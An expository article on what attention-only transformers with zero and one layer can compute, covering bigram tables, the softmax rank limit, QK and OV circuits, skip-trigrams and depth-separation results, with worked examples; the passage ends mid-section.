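# What attention-only transformers with zero, one and two layers can compute

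## Attention-only transformers and what a claim about depth asserts

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and nearly every current language model is one. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. An attention-only transformer omits the MLPs. Researchers study these small models because someone might plausibly work out from the trained weights what they compute. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into procedures a person can follow.

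Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic gave the standard account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which examines attention-only models with zero, one and two layers. They argued that a zero-layer model can at best reproduce bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. A one-layer model amounts to a bigram model plus a collection of skip-trigrams, patterns "A ... B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the score of C as the next token. A two-layer model can perform induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

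These claims are about depth, the number of attention layers applied one after another. How strong they are depends on what "can" and "cannot" mean in them, which is hard to specify without describing the architecture.

### From tokens to logits

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in the models of Elhage and colleagues). The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column per token, and the column for the token at position $i$ becomes a vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries. Each position has such a vector throughout the model, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so a later layer can remove something only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token, turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for each possible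 next token. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Here is one head in full, with $x_i$ as the residual stream when the layer begins:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} \;\;(j \le i), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

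The head first computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every pair of a current position $i$ and a source position $j$. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each source vector by the matrix $W_{OV}$, and its output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the results. If the vectors are stacked as columns of a matrix $X$, the weights are $A = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top W_{QK} X)$ and the output is $W_{OV} X A^\top$. The causal mask restricts $j$ to $j \le i$, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token from the text instead of learning to predict it.

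Programmers store the two matrices as products of smaller matrices. $W_{QK}$ is $W_Q^\top W_K$, where $W_Q$ produces a "query" from the current position and $W_K$ a "key" from the source. $W_{OV}$ is $W_O W_V$, where $W_V$ produces a "value" from the source and $W_O$ writes it back into the stream. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, a layer typically has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, so $d$ is 768. Both products are 768-by-768 matrices of rank at most 64, so a single head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

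The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream, giving $x_i + \sum_h h_i$. Textbooks usually describe this step as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same sum and lets an analyst treat each head as a separate contribution.

Where a head attends is separate from what it carries. $W_{QK}$ affects the output only through the attention weights $A$, and $W_{OV}$ has no influence on those weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every head's attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity is in the attention weights. Because the weights at a position must add up to 1, a high score for one source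 token lowers the weight on all the others. $A_{ij}$ therefore depends on every token up to position $i$, not just on the tokens at $i$ and $j$, which matters a good deal for the one-layer case.

The formula so far does not account for token order, so swapping two earlier tokens in a one-layer model would leave the output at the current position unchanged. Many transformers fix this by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. Elhage and colleagues instead add the position vector immediately before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Position can then influence where a head attends (one head in their one-layer model attends strongly to the current or previous token), but position vectors never enter the residual stream, so heads cannot move them between token positions.

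### What the simplification leaves out

Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers for two reasons. First, attention heads posed problems that earlier circuit-tracing work on vision networks had not faced, and studying them in isolation allows an unusually clean mathematical treatment, because an analyst can multiply out the layers and write the logits as a sum over paths through the model (path expansion). Second, they had made little progress in understanding MLPs, which they call "a major weakness of our work".

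By their count, MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An attention-only analysis can cover less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with the MLP layers. Leaving out the MLPs also changes what a model of a given depth can compute, so a limit proved for attention-only models does not automatically apply to ordinary ones.

They treat two further simplifications as superficial. The first is to omit biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, because a model can imitate them with a stream dimension that always equals 1. The second is to omit layer normalisation, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads it. Neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the subtraction of the mean, which is a fixed linear operation, along with the learned scale and offset. They can't absorb the division by the vector's spread, because the divisor changes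 with the input. The trained models in their study use layer normalisation, so the equations describe those models only up to this variable factor.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

An architecture's expressivity is the set of functions that some setting of its weights can compute, whether or not training finds that setting. The claim "a model of this depth cannot do the task" may mean that no such model can do it at any size, that none can do it at a reasonable size, or that training does not find weights that do it.

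Some tasks are impossible for a model of a given depth, whatever its weights. A zero-layer model's output at a position depends only on the token at that position. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Peru is" end in the same token, so the model must give both the same prediction. A bigger vocabulary, a wider residual stream or more exact arithmetic would not change that.

In other results, the obstacle is size. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define size as the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. They prove that a one-layer model needs a size at least proportional to $n$ to perform induction on inputs of length $n$, while a two-layer model can do so with a size on the order of $\log n$. The title omits the size condition. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of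 hand-built constructions, limits the impossibility to single-layer models whose size stays constant or grows more slowly than the input length.

In other cases, suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva et al.) analyses single-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each token's probabilities depend on the tokens just before it. The best solution is the bigram rule, which even a zero-layer model can represent. But for some data and some architectures, training can get stuck at a bad local minimum of the loss, the unigram solution, which ignores context and predicts each token by its overall frequency.

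A function that a transformer can express can still be very hard to learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) studies sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to an input that alter the output. It proves that, on long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many inputs with zero sensitivity, and concludes that functions without such inputs are unlearnable at sufficient length. Its examples are parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and FIRST, which returns the first bit. At any fixed length, one head attending to the first position computes FIRST, so a lack of expressive power hardly explains the difficulty. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) likewise notes that transformers can be explicitly constructed to compute parity, although experiments have consistently found it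 hard to train them to do so.

A failed training run is weak evidence about expressivity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that the model may have overfitted because it was too large, or it may have been a suitable size but had a loss landscape too rugged for gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues report that induction heads, the components they credit with induction, develop only in models with at least two layers. This finding is about trained models and one particular mechanism, so it takes a separate argument to show that no one-layer model could do the same task by other means.

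### What a depth claim has to hold fixed

A shallow model can sometimes make up for missing depth with more heads, a larger embedding dimension or more precise arithmetic. These three are not interchangeable, at least in one layer, although Sanford and colleagues multiply them together to measure a model's size.

Take a one-layer model with a single head that must read two bits, followed by a fixed query token, and report whether the bits differ. Let $g$ be the logit for "same" minus the logit for "different". The current token never varies, so the direct path from embedding to unembedding contributes a constant $c$, and the head contributes a fraction $N/D$ whose denominator is the positive softmax sum. Both $N$ and $D$ are sums of terms that each depend on at most one of the bits. Multiplying $g$ by $D$ keeps its sign and gives $G = cD + N$, again a sum of that kind, and for any such sum

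$$G(0,0) + G(1,1) = G(0,1) + G(1,0).$$

The task requires the left side to be at least zero (counting ties as "same") and the right side to be negative. No weights satisfy both, whatever the embedding dimension or precision.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, extend this to any number of heads. With $k$ heads, clearing the denominators leaves products of $k$ factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. With $k+1$ bits, every product is independent of at least one bit, so the same cancellation follows. This means $k$ heads cannot compute the parity of $k+1$ bits at any dimension or precision, though they can compute the parity of $k$ bits. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that with $k$ heads and a yes-or-no output, raising the embedding dimension above $2k+1$ does not make any more functions computable.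 This is compatible with the bound of Sanford and colleagues, which gives a minimum for the product but does not imply that more of one factor can make up for less of another.

Extra heads can replace depth, but the number needed can be very large. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that one layer with $2^n$ heads can compute every yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, so no such function on inputs of a fixed length strictly requires more than one layer. At 20 bits, however, the construction may use over a million heads. A counting argument shows that almost all functions of $n$ bits need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads in one layer, but it doesn't identify a specific one. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether there is an explicit function that a few layers can compute with a moderate number of heads but that a single layer can compute only with exponentially many.

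Depth separations reappear when a single set of weights must handle inputs of every length. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that each added layer gives strictly more power to transformers of this kind that round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. Their test task is recognising strings made of a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's. One layer is enough for three blocks but not for four. In their training runs, one-layer models reached 22 per cent accuracy on the four-block task and two-layer models reached 100. If the length is fixed at $n$, however, the four-block task is a function of $n$ bits, and one layer with $2^n$ heads can compute it. This is consistent with their theorem because the number of heads here grows with the input length, while the theorem concerns a single model used at every length. Yang and colleagues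 compare their result with three earlier depth separations and find that these differ in whether attention is the usual softmax or an idealised version that picks a single position, whether the proof relies on an unproven conjecture, and whether the parameters may change with input length.

Theorems of this sort cover all possible weights, but finding out what one trained model does takes other methods. Weight inspection draws conclusions from a model's parameters without running it on inputs. For example, Elhage and colleagues multiply $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ for a head and search the resulting table for its largest entries. A behavioural test draws conclusions from outputs or activations on chosen inputs, as when they give a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times and check where its heads attend. The weights in principle cover every input, but for a 50,000-token vocabulary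 the table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, so an analyst has to sample or summarise it. The results of a behavioural test are easier to read but cover only the inputs tried. If either method establishes that a trained model performs a task, then weights for that task exist at that depth, but a model's failure doesn't rule them out.

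## Zero-layer models predict from the current token alone

Without attention layers, nothing stands between the embedding and the unembedding. If $e_a$ is the column of $W_E$ for the current token $a$, and $u_b$ the row of $W_U$ for a possible next token $b$, the logit of $b$ is their dot product. The whole model is one matrix,

$$T = W_U W_E, \qquad T_{ba} = u_b^\top e_a ,$$

with a column for each current token and a row for each next token. Elhage and colleagues add position information only inside attention heads, so a zero-layer model of their kind applies the same table everywhere in the text. MLP layers would not let such a model compute anything more. An MLP works on one position at a time, and training can already give each token any vector $e_a$ it likes.

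### The best achievable loss

Every text that ends in $a$ gets the same column of $T$, so the model has a single distribution $q(\cdot \mid a)$ to cover all of them. Let $P(a)$ be the share of positions where $a$ is the current token, and $P(b \mid a)$ the share of those where $b$ comes next. The training loss is the average of $-\ln q$ for the token that actually follows, in units called nats:

$$L = -\sum_a P(a) \sum_b P(b \mid a) \ln q(b \mid a) = H + \sum_a P(a)\, D(a).$$

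Here $H = -\sum_a P(a) \sum_b P(b \mid a) \ln P(b \mid a)$ is the conditional entropy of the next token given the current one, a property of the text alone. The other term averages $D(a) = \sum_b P(b \mid a) \ln \frac{P(b \mid a)}{q(b \mid a)}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $q$ matches $P$. No choice of weights can therefore bring the loss below $H$, and a model reaches $H$ exactly when its predictions are the bigram frequencies. In terms of logits, this means

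$$T_{ba} = \ln P(b \mid a) + c_a .$$

The constant $c_a$ can be anything, because the softmax cancels whatever a column has in common.

A model that also uses earlier tokens can achieve a loss below $H$, by at most the average amount those tokens reduce the remaining uncertainty about the next token.

### A four-word example

Take a text of 33 words that uses only "north", "east", "south" and "west". It has 32 adjacent pairs, with these counts:

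| Current word | north next | east next | south next | west next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| east | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| south | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| west | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each word begins eight pairs. After "north", the probabilities are 1/8 for "north", 1/2 for "east", 1/4 for "south" and 1/8 for "west". Their logarithms are −2.079, −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, which can serve as logits. Adding 2.079 to all four gives 0, 1.386, 0.693 and 0, the logarithms of the raw counts, and the softmax turns these into the same probabilities. With four embedding dimensions, $W_E$ can be the identity matrix and $W_U$ can hold the table of logits, with a column for each current word.

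The other rows contain the same four numbers in a different order, so every word leaves the same uncertainty about its successor:

$$H = \tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac14 \ln 4 + \tfrac18 \ln 8 + \tfrac18 \ln 8 = 1.75 \ln 2 \approx 1.213 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that ignored even the current word would give each word a probability of 1/4 and have a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Knowing the current word lowers the loss by about 0.173 nats.

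### The rank limit

In practice, models have fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary. $T$ is the product of a matrix with $d$ columns and a matrix with $d$ rows, so its rank is at most $d$, regardless of training. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how this limits predictions, using the matrix $A$ of true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per next token. Adding a constant to all the logits for a context leaves its distribution unchanged, and such shifts change the rank of the matrix by at most 1. So if $d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1$, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context.

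In the compass example, $A$ has rank 4. Three dimensions are enough, because subtracting the mean from each word's logits removes one dimension. Two dimensions can't reproduce the table, though they can come close. Place the embeddings of the four words at their compass bearings on a circle of radius 1. Give each word an unembedding vector of length 0.857, turned 110 degrees anticlockwise from its embedding. The model's predictions then depend only on the turn from the current word to the next:

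| Turn from current to next word | Share in the text | Two-dimensional model |
|---|---|---|
| quarter turn clockwise | 16/32 | 15/32 |
| half turn | 8/32 | 9/32 |
| no turn | 4/32 | 5/32 |
| quarter turn anticlockwise | 4/32 | 3/32 |

Its loss is 1.224 nats, only 0.011 above the minimum. Opposite vectors on the circle have opposite logits, so the product of the two quarter-turn probabilities must equal the product of the other two (15 × 3 = 9 × 5). The true shares don't satisfy this equality, so the model can't match them exactly.

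Real tables are much larger. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) counts about 130 million distinct bigrams in a corpus of educational web text, using OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens. The full table has about 2.5 billion cells, whereas a zero-layer model with 768 dimensions has about 77 million weights. Roughly 95 per cent of the cells are empty, and a model with finite logits can't match them exactly, because a probability of zero requires a logit of minus infinity. The model's loss can therefore approach the entropy of the raw counts but can't reach it, whatever its dimension.

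Deeper models have the same rank limit, because their last step also multiplies a $d$-dimensional vector by $W_U$. Yang, Dai and colleagues studied the limit in recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, and their contexts were whole preceding texts. They suspected that the log-probability matrix of natural language has a very high rank but conceded that this is hard to prove. They averaged several softmax distributions, which avoids the limit because the logarithm of an average is not linear in the logits. Averaging the vectors before a single softmax would not avoid it, and neither does adding more attention heads. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, averaging the distributions lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 57.3 to 54.44 with slightly fewer parameters, a reduction in loss of about 0.05 nats per word.

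### Putting the right successor first

Two dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size if the model only has to give the right next token the highest logit. Suppose the unembedding vectors $u_b$ are distinct points on a circle of radius 1, and each token $a$ has the embedding $e_a = u_{s(a)}$, where $s(a)$ is the successor that should score highest. The logit of $b$ is then the cosine of the angle between $u_b$ and $u_{s(a)}$, which is 1 for the chosen successor and less than 1 for every other token. Several tokens can share a successor. One dimension is not enough, because only the tokens with the largest and smallest unembedding coordinates could ever score highest.

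If each token had only one possible successor, lengthening these vectors would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A low rank therefore doesn't always raise the loss much, but it does require precision. With 50,000 tokens evenly spaced on the circle, the chosen successor scores only about eight billionths higher than its neighbours, a difference too small for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve near 1.

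The circle works because no point on it lies inside the region spanned by the others. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that a token whose unembedding vector does lie inside that region can never be the model's top prediction. They searched seven language models, including GPT-2, and found no such tokens. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, mostly rare word fragments.

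Ranking all the tokens correctly is much harder than getting the top one right. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez count the rankings possible in a given number of dimensions. In two dimensions, four tokens can appear in 12 of their 24 possible orders, and ten tokens can appear in 90 of more than 3.6 million.

Putting a chosen set of successors ahead of all other tokens is a task between these extremes. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) studied classifiers that decide yes or no for each label separately. They built the output rows from cosines and sines of $k$ frequencies plus a constant, and proved that $2k+1$ dimensions can then produce any set of up to $k$ labels. In a softmax model the constant adds the same amount to every logit, so it can be dropped, which leaves $2k$ dimensions. With exact arithmetic, 768 dimensions could put any 384 chosen successors of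 each token ahead of the rest of the vocabulary. The rank limit thus restricts the probabilities far more than it restricts which tokens are most likely.

### The link to word embeddings

Researchers had met this kind of factorisation before transformers existed. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), analysed a training method from word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word. The method trains the dot product of a word vector and a context vector to tell real word-context pairs from random ones, with $k$ random pairs for each real one. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero, and assuming enough dimensions, they found that the best dot product is

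$$\vec w \cdot \vec c = \ln \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)} - \ln k .$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Elhage and colleagues note the parallel with the zero-layer model. The exact relation is that $\ln P(b \mid a)$ equals the PMI of $a$ and $b$ plus $\ln P(b)$. Since $\ln P(b)$ depends only on the next token, one additional dimension can represent it.

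Word2vec's context is any word within a few places on either side, while a zero-layer model's table covers only the next token. Levy and Goldberg also show that another method, noise-contrastive estimation, targets log conditional probabilities, which is closer to the transformer's target than word2vec's is.

Levy and Goldberg's analysis shows that when there are too few dimensions for an exact fit, errors on frequent pairs add more to the loss, so the vectors fit those pairs first. The zero-layer loss has a similar bias, since it weights each $D(a)$ by how common $a$ is. On English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and one random pair per real one, they found that the trained vectors missed the optimal value of the objective by 31.4 per cent at 100 dimensions and by 7.4 per cent at 1,000. These figures include any error from incomplete optimization, so they don't isolate the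 effect of having too few dimensions.

### Reading the table from the weights

An analyst can find a trained zero-layer model's predictions without running it on any text, by computing $T = W_U W_E$ and applying the softmax to each column. The analyst reads the product because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary: for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_E$ with $MW_E$ and $W_U$ with $W_UM^{-1}$ leaves $T$ unchanged. The method also works with layer normalisation, because the divisor depends only on the current token and the analyst can apply it to that token's column. In deeper models, layer normalisation makes weight reading only approximate.

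The resulting probabilities can be compared directly with the corpus frequencies. Raw logits and log-frequencies can be compared only after subtracting the mean of each column, because of the free constant $c_a$. A natural summary of the mismatch is $\sum_a P(a) D(a)$, the amount by which the loss exceeds $H$. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses a closely related measure for a deeper model during training. It computes the cross-entropy between the corpus bigram distribution and the model's prediction at 5,000 sampled positions, then compares the average with the bigram entropy, which is the lowest possible value. This is a behavioural test, since a deeper model's prediction depends on the text around the token.

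The counts are a weak standard for rare pairs. In the web corpus above, about three quarters of the distinct bigrams occur five times or fewer, so where a model's estimates for these bigrams differ from the counts, the model's may well be more accurate.

Elhage and colleagues derive the bigram claim from the formula and give no measured loss for a trained zero-layer model. A published replication with numbers is hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from larger models trained on artificial data. Makkuva and colleagues trained single-layer transformers, which include an MLP, on Markov chains in which only the current symbol affects the next. In all five runs they examined, attention contributed negligibly compared with the connection that carries the current token's embedding past it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* generated text from a bigram table of about 33 million pairs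 and trained two-layer transformers on it. Although the task needs no attention, the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters. The difficulty of fitting a large bigram table into a small model could explain this, but the experiment doesn't separate the rank limit from other limits of small models.

### The direct path in deeper models

The product $W_U W_E$ also appears in every deeper transformer as the direct path, which runs from embedding to unembedding and bypasses all the layers. Its contribution to the logits still depends only on the current token, but it no longer has to match the bigram table because other paths can carry some of the same information.

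Suppose a one-layer model has a head that always attends fully to the current position. The head adds $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ to the logits, which is another table indexed by the current token. The training loss depends only on the sum of this table and the direct path's table, $W_U (I + W_{OV}) W_E$, so the data don't determine how the sum is split between the two paths. Real heads also attend to other tokens, and in a one-layer model they add skip-trigrams, but training still adjusts all the paths together to reduce a single loss, so the direct path ends up with whatever part of the prediction the other paths don't supply.

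Elhage and colleagues call this a kind of "residual". They give no measurements, but their impression is that it often helps with bigrams that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Other parts of a model might raise the scores of surnames after any first name, and the direct path would then only need to add the preference for "Obama".

Despite the name "unembedding", $W_U$ should not be the inverse of $W_E$, because a model with an exact inverse would give its highest score to the token it had just read. Some transformers save parameters by using the transpose of $W_E$ as $W_U$, which restricts the direct path further by making $T$ symmetric. "Obama" after "Barack" then gets the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama", and other paths have to make the first order more likely than the second.

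In ordinary transformers, much of the computation behind bigram predictions seems to happen outside $W_U W_E$. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained language models of up to a billion parameters for small sets of weights that produce bigram predictions. They found such sets, some with less than 0.2 per cent of the model's parameters, concentrated in the first MLP layer. Attention-only models have no MLP layers, so the finding doesn't show which of their components produce bigram predictions. It does show that a poor match between $W_U W_E$ and the corpus counts doesn't mean a deeper model lacks bigram knowledge.

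## One-layer models and the skip-trigrams in their weights

An attention layer lets earlier tokens affect the prediction. In a one-layer model, the table $W_U W_E$ from the zero-layer model remains as one term in a sum, and each head adds another term. Elhage and colleagues derive this sum by path expansion, which turns the model's weights into tables whose rows and columns are tokens.

### Multiplying out the layers

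Let the matrix $t$ stand for the text, with one column per position. Each column is all zeros except for a 1 in the row of the token at that position. Three steps then lead to the logits $L$:

$$X = W_E\,t, \qquad X' = X + \sum_h W_{OV}^h X (A^h)^\top, \qquad L = W_U X' .$$

Substituting each step into the next gives

$$L = W_U W_E\, t \;+\; \sum_h W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\; t\,(A^h)^\top .$$

The three steps correspond to the model's layers, and each term of the sum corresponds to a route through them. A model with 12 heads has 13 routes, the direct path plus one through each head. No route passes through two heads, because all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it.

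The attention weights $A^h$ also depend on the tokens. Replacing $X$ by $W_E\,t$ in the formula for attention gives $A^h = \mathrm{softmax}(t^\top W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\, t)$. Each head therefore comes with two vocabulary-by-vocabulary tables,

$$S^h = W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E \quad\text{(the QK circuit)}, \qquad O^h = W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \quad\text{(the OV circuit)}.$$

Suppose the current position $i$ holds token $b$, and position $j$ holds token $a_j$. With $T = W_U W_E$ as before, the logit of a possible next token $c$ is

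$$\ell(c) = T_{cb} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, O^h_{c a_j}, \qquad A^h_{ij} = \frac{\exp S^h_{b a_j}}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp S^h_{b a_k}} .$$

The entry $S^h_{ba}$ is the score of source token $a$ when $b$ is the current token. Only differences within a row affect the attention weights. If $a$ scores 1 higher than $a'$ in row $b$, each occurrence of $a$ gets about 2.7 times the weight of each occurrence of $a'$. The head adds $O^h_{ca}$ times its total weight on $a$ to the logit of $c$. Only differences within a column of $O^h$ affect the prediction, as in the zero-layer table. A skip-trigram "a ... b c" is a pair of large entries, $S^h_{ba}$ and $O^h_{ca}$, that share a source token.

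The tables $T$ and $O^h$ are not quite unique. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, adding the same vector to every column of $O^h$ and subtracting it from every column of $T$ leaves all the logits unchanged. So if a head raises the logit of "the" whatever token it attends to, that effect could equally be attributed to the direct path.

Layer normalisation is easier to handle here than in deeper models. The heads read only token embeddings, so Elhage and colleagues normalise each column of $W_E$ once, before computing the heads' tables. The normalisation before the unembedding varies with the text, but it divides all 13 terms at a position by the same number, so it makes the whole prediction sharper or flatter.

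*Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) notes that a head's inner dimension, typically 64 here, caps the rank of both its tables. A head of that size has 196,608 weights of its own, but its two tables have about 5 billion entries in total, so training can't set each entry independently.

### A worked example

Tokenizers often attach the space before a word to the word. For many less common words, the version with a space is a single token and the version without one is split. For example, " Ralph" is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Suppose the model has one head, the text consists of the four tokens " Ralph", " laughed", a line break and "R", and the only possible continuations are "ob", "uth" and "alph".

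In the head's QK table, the row for "R" has a score of 4 for " Ralph" and 0 for the other three tokens. Exponentiating gives 54.6, 1, 1 and 1, so " Ralph" receives $54.6/57.6 = 0.948$ of the attention. In the OV table, the column for " Ralph" has 3 in the row for "alph", and every other relevant entry is 0. The head therefore adds $0.948 \times 3 = 2.84$ to the logit of "alph".

| Next token | Logit from direct path | Probability without the head | Logit with the head | Probability with the head |
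|---|---|---|---|---|
| ob | 2 | 66.5% | 2 | 27.1% |
| uth | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 10.0% |
| alph | 0 | 9.0% | 2.84 | 63.0% |

The same entries have less effect in a longer text. If 100 other tokens, each with a score of 0, share the attention with " Ralph", its attention weight drops to 0.353 and the probability of "alph" drops to 22 per cent. The two entries determine the direction of the change, but its size also depends on the other tokens. Because tokens compete for attention, a head can do things that a plain list of skip-trigrams can't.

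### Holding the attention fixed

The frozen-attention experiment gives a reason to read the two tables separately. Holding the recorded attention weights fixed makes each $A^h_{ij}$ a constant, so the expanded formula becomes a weighted sum in which each token contributes its own column of $O^h$.

For a given text, this splits every logit exactly among the tokens. In the example, the logit for "alph" gets 0 from the direct path, 2.84 from " Ralph" and 0 from the other tokens.

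The logits are linear in the tokens only while the attention weights are fixed, so the split does not predict what would happen if the text changed. Suppose " Ruth" replaces " laughed", and " Ruth" also scores 4 in the row for "R" and adds up to 3 to the logit of "uth". With the old attention weights, " Ruth" gets a weight of 0.017 and adds 0.05 to "uth", while the contribution to "alph" remains 2.84. When the model runs on the new text, the two names share the attention almost equally and each adds 1.47.

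### What the trained heads contain

Elhage and colleagues trained one-layer models on ordinary text and searched the expanded tables for large entries. For their main examples, they picked source tokens that showed something interesting, then listed the highest-scoring current tokens and the most strongly raised next tokens for each. They also published unselected lists of the largest entries for several models.

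Most of the heads use much of their capacity for copying. Attending to a token raises the probability that the same token comes next and, to a lesser extent, the probability of similar tokens. The QK table limits this copying mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of reading notes on the study, describes one of its examples, in which the source token is "perfect" and the current tokens that attend to it most are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". "Perfect" then becomes much more likely as the next token, and "super", "absolute" and "pure" become somewhat more likely. By a test based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one model are copying heads.

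The rank limit may explain why similar words rise together. To boost each of 50,000 tokens without affecting the others, a table would need a rank of about 50,000. With rank 64, a head can still give every token its own highest entry, but tokens with nearby vectors get nearly the same boost. A zero-layer model can similarly put each token's successor first by using points on a circle. During training, these shared boosts do the least harm if the tokens with nearby vectors are words that would fit in the same place.

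This kind of copying uses the text at hand, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as very primitive in-context learning. It can also easily produce wrong predictions. The reading notes give the example of a sentence in which people see a dog panting and agree that it is a hot day. "Dog" is in the text and often follows "hot", so a copying head would push the model towards predicting "dog" after "hot". The head has no information about what came before "dog" the first time, only that "dog" occurred and is a plausible word after "hot".

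Split words are a less obvious case, and some heads seem to specialise partly in them. When the current token is a fragment such as "R", these heads attend to complete words it might begin, such as " Ralph", and make the remaining fragment, "alph", more likely. Elhage and colleagues note that this somewhat resembles induction, which otherwise appears in their two-layer models. A single head can do it because the whole name is one earlier token, which both matches "R" in the QK table and supplies "alph" in the OV table. In ordinary induction, the matching token and the copied token are at different positions.

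Other entries reflect the formats in the training data. An earlier "lambda" makes `$\lambda`, the code for the Greek letter in the typesetting language LaTeX, more likely, and an earlier "nbsp" does the same for `>&nbsp`, the escape sequence for a non-breaking space after an HTML tag. Such patterns often depend on how the tokenizer divides the text. These models' tokenizer keeps backslashes separate from letters, so a token after a backslash in LaTeX must be a command. It also merges runs of spaces, so a single token can encode how far a line of code is indented.

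Some skip-trigrams make sense only to a reader with the right background knowledge. "Israel ... K" raises "nes", which looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know that Israel's parliament is called the Knesset. A pattern that nobody recognises may therefore still be sensible. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions.

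### Heads that attend by position

The tables so far ignore word order. With the position vectors $p_i$ and $p_j$ included, the score is really

$$(e_b + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_a + p_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives the entry $S_{ba}$ plus three terms that involve positions. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so the attention weight is proportional to a factor for the source's position times a factor for its token. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* uses this split to draw a positional pattern for each head, which is the attention that would result if every token were identical. Each head's pattern depends slightly on the current token, but for every first-layer head in GPT-2 small, its overall character stays the same as that token changes.

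A few heads in the one-layer models are mainly positional. Sinusoidal position vectors make this possible, because moving along the text amounts to rotating the vector. With a single frequency $\omega$, let $p_j = (\cos \omega j, \sin \omega j)$ and let $W_{QK}$ rotate a vector by the angle $\omega$. The position score is then

$$p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j = \cos\big(\omega(i - j - 1)\big),$$

which is largest when $j = i - 1$, the position just before the current one. A cosine repeats, so one frequency would also favour positions a full cycle away, but combining several frequencies suppresses the repeats.

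If a head always attends one step back, its term in the logits is $O_{ca}$, where $a$ is the token before the current one. The direct path adds $T_{cb}$, so three adjacent tokens $a$, $b$, $c$ get the score $O_{ca} + T_{cb}$, which sums one table entry for the first and third tokens and another for the second and third. Position also matters for heads that respond to particular tokens. The models read up to 2,048 tokens at once, and an attention score that depended only on tokens would be the same for "keep" 1,500 tokens ago as for "keep" three words ago. A head can better predict phrases such as "keep it in mind" if its attention score falls with distance.

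### The "keep ... in bay" error

The two tables restrict each other. For a given source token $a$, a head's effect on the next token $c$ after the current token $b$ has roughly the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c),$$

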